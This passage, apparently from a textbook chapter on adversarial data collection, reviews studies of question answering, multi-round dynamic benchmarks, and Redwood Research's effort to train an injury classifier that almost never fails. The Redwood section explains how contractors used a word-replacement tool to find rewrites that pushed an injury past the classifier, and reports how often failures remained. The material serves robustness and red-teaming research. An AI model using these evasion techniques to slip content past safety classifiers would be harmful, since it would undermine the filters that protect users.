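In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers to compose questions either with a model to fool or without one, so the two groups should not have differed in skill. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but worse on a varied collection of test sets from other sources.

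A numerical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 90% of ordinary questions ask for a name or date and 10% require arithmetic, and that the current model gets 5% of the name and date questions and half of the arithmetic questions wrong. Its mistakes on names and dates make up 4.5% of all questions, and its mistakes on arithmetic make up 5%. If writers find each kind of mistake in proportion to how often it occurs, 53% of the adversarial questions will require arithmetic. A training set of 10,000 adversarial questions would contain about 5,300 arithmetic questions, compared with 1,000 in an ordinary set of the same size. The number of name and date questions would fall from 9,000 to about 4,700, and all of these would be unusual enough to fool the model.

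Such a training set suits a test with the same mixture of questions. The new model may do worse on ordinary questions because it has seen few of the simple cases that the old model could answer. *Adversarial NLI* reduced this risk by keeping the ordinary data in the training set.

### More rounds

After one round, the data reflect the weaknesses of a single model. If the researchers train a new model on these data and ask the writers to fool it, the old tricks stop working, so the writers have to find new ones. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested this over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. They used the task from *Adversarial NLI* with only a small set of passages, and collected statements with and without a model to fool. On a test set written by experts, models trained on the adversarial statements made 26% fewer errors than models trained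 on the others. The adversarial statements were also more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure, and had fewer accidental clues to the correct label.

Twenty rounds helped here, but further rounds may not. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2023) analyses a process that alternates between training a model and collecting inputs it gets wrong. It proves that performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds, even if all labels are correct.

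Progress can slow down as rounds accumulate, because the newest failures count for less in the pooled data. Suppose a developer pools the data from ten equally large rounds and trains a model that gets 5% of the pool wrong. The newest round makes up 10% of the pool, so the model may still be wrong on half of it. If the developer gives the newest failures more weight, the model may repeat mistakes it had already corrected.

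Wrong labels make the limits stricter, which is consistent with the earlier calculation that two thirds of the apparent counterexamples were label noise. Shirali and colleagues also show that a more complicated scheme, in which rounds of collection and training build on one another in a hierarchy, guarantees more progress than a simple sequence. The theorem of Głuch and Urbanke is compatible with the stalling result because their learner may submit rules with deliberately reversed labels to get exactly the inputs it needs, whereas the simple sequence only collects failures of the current model.

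### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a classifier that would almost never fail. Given three sentences of a story, a language model at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, generated a fourth. The classifier had to block any fourth sentence in which a character was injured. Unlike attackers limited to small changes, the human attackers could write anything, including sentences the language model would be very unlikely to produce.

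The researchers collected adversarial examples in three ways:

- Contractors wrote their own stories with an injury that the classifier missed, which produced 1,492 labelled examples.
- GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, paraphrased these stories. The researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless, and people labelled all 12,514 of them.
- Contractors rewrote existing stories with a special tool, which produced 4,904 labelled examples.

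The tool highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the injury score most. The contractor had to get the score below 5% while keeping the injury in the story. In an informal test, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool, but only one in 3.5 hours without the word replacements.

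In the final comparison, all four classifiers trained on the same number of labeled examples, 166,210. The researchers removed an ordinary example for each adversarial one they added, so the final classifier had 147,300 ordinary examples and 18,910 adversarial ones. Only 3% of its training set came from the tool.

Contractors took about twice as long to find a failure of the final classifier as of the original one. In the published version of the paper, the time rises from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The tool therefore speeds up the search by less than a factor of two, much less than in the informal test. In eight hours with the tool, someone would still find about 18 failures of the final classifier, compared with 37 of the original. The adversarial examples, which made up 11% of the training set, clearly improved the classifier but did not come close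 to eliminating its failures.

The same number of labels can also take different amounts of work. About 62% of the 4,904 rewrites, or roughly 3,000, contained an injury. Ziegler and colleagues report that each successful example took about 13 minutes early in the data collection and 22 minutes later. At these rates, the contractors spent between 660 and 1,100 hours on this 3% of the training set, not counting the time to label it.

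On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Among 100,033 new examples, 2,447 contained an injury, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that injuries appeared in 0.003% of the sentences that passed the original classifier and 0.002% of those that passed the final one. With so few failures, the test could not have detected even a halving of the true rate. The rates were low mainly because the threshold was very cautious, and the classifiers rejected about 30% of random examples.

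The researchers also tested each classifier on the attacks that contractors had written against the others. The final classifier caught more of these attacks than the earlier classifiers did. The attacks that fooled it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, so most of its remaining weaknesses had probably been there from the start.
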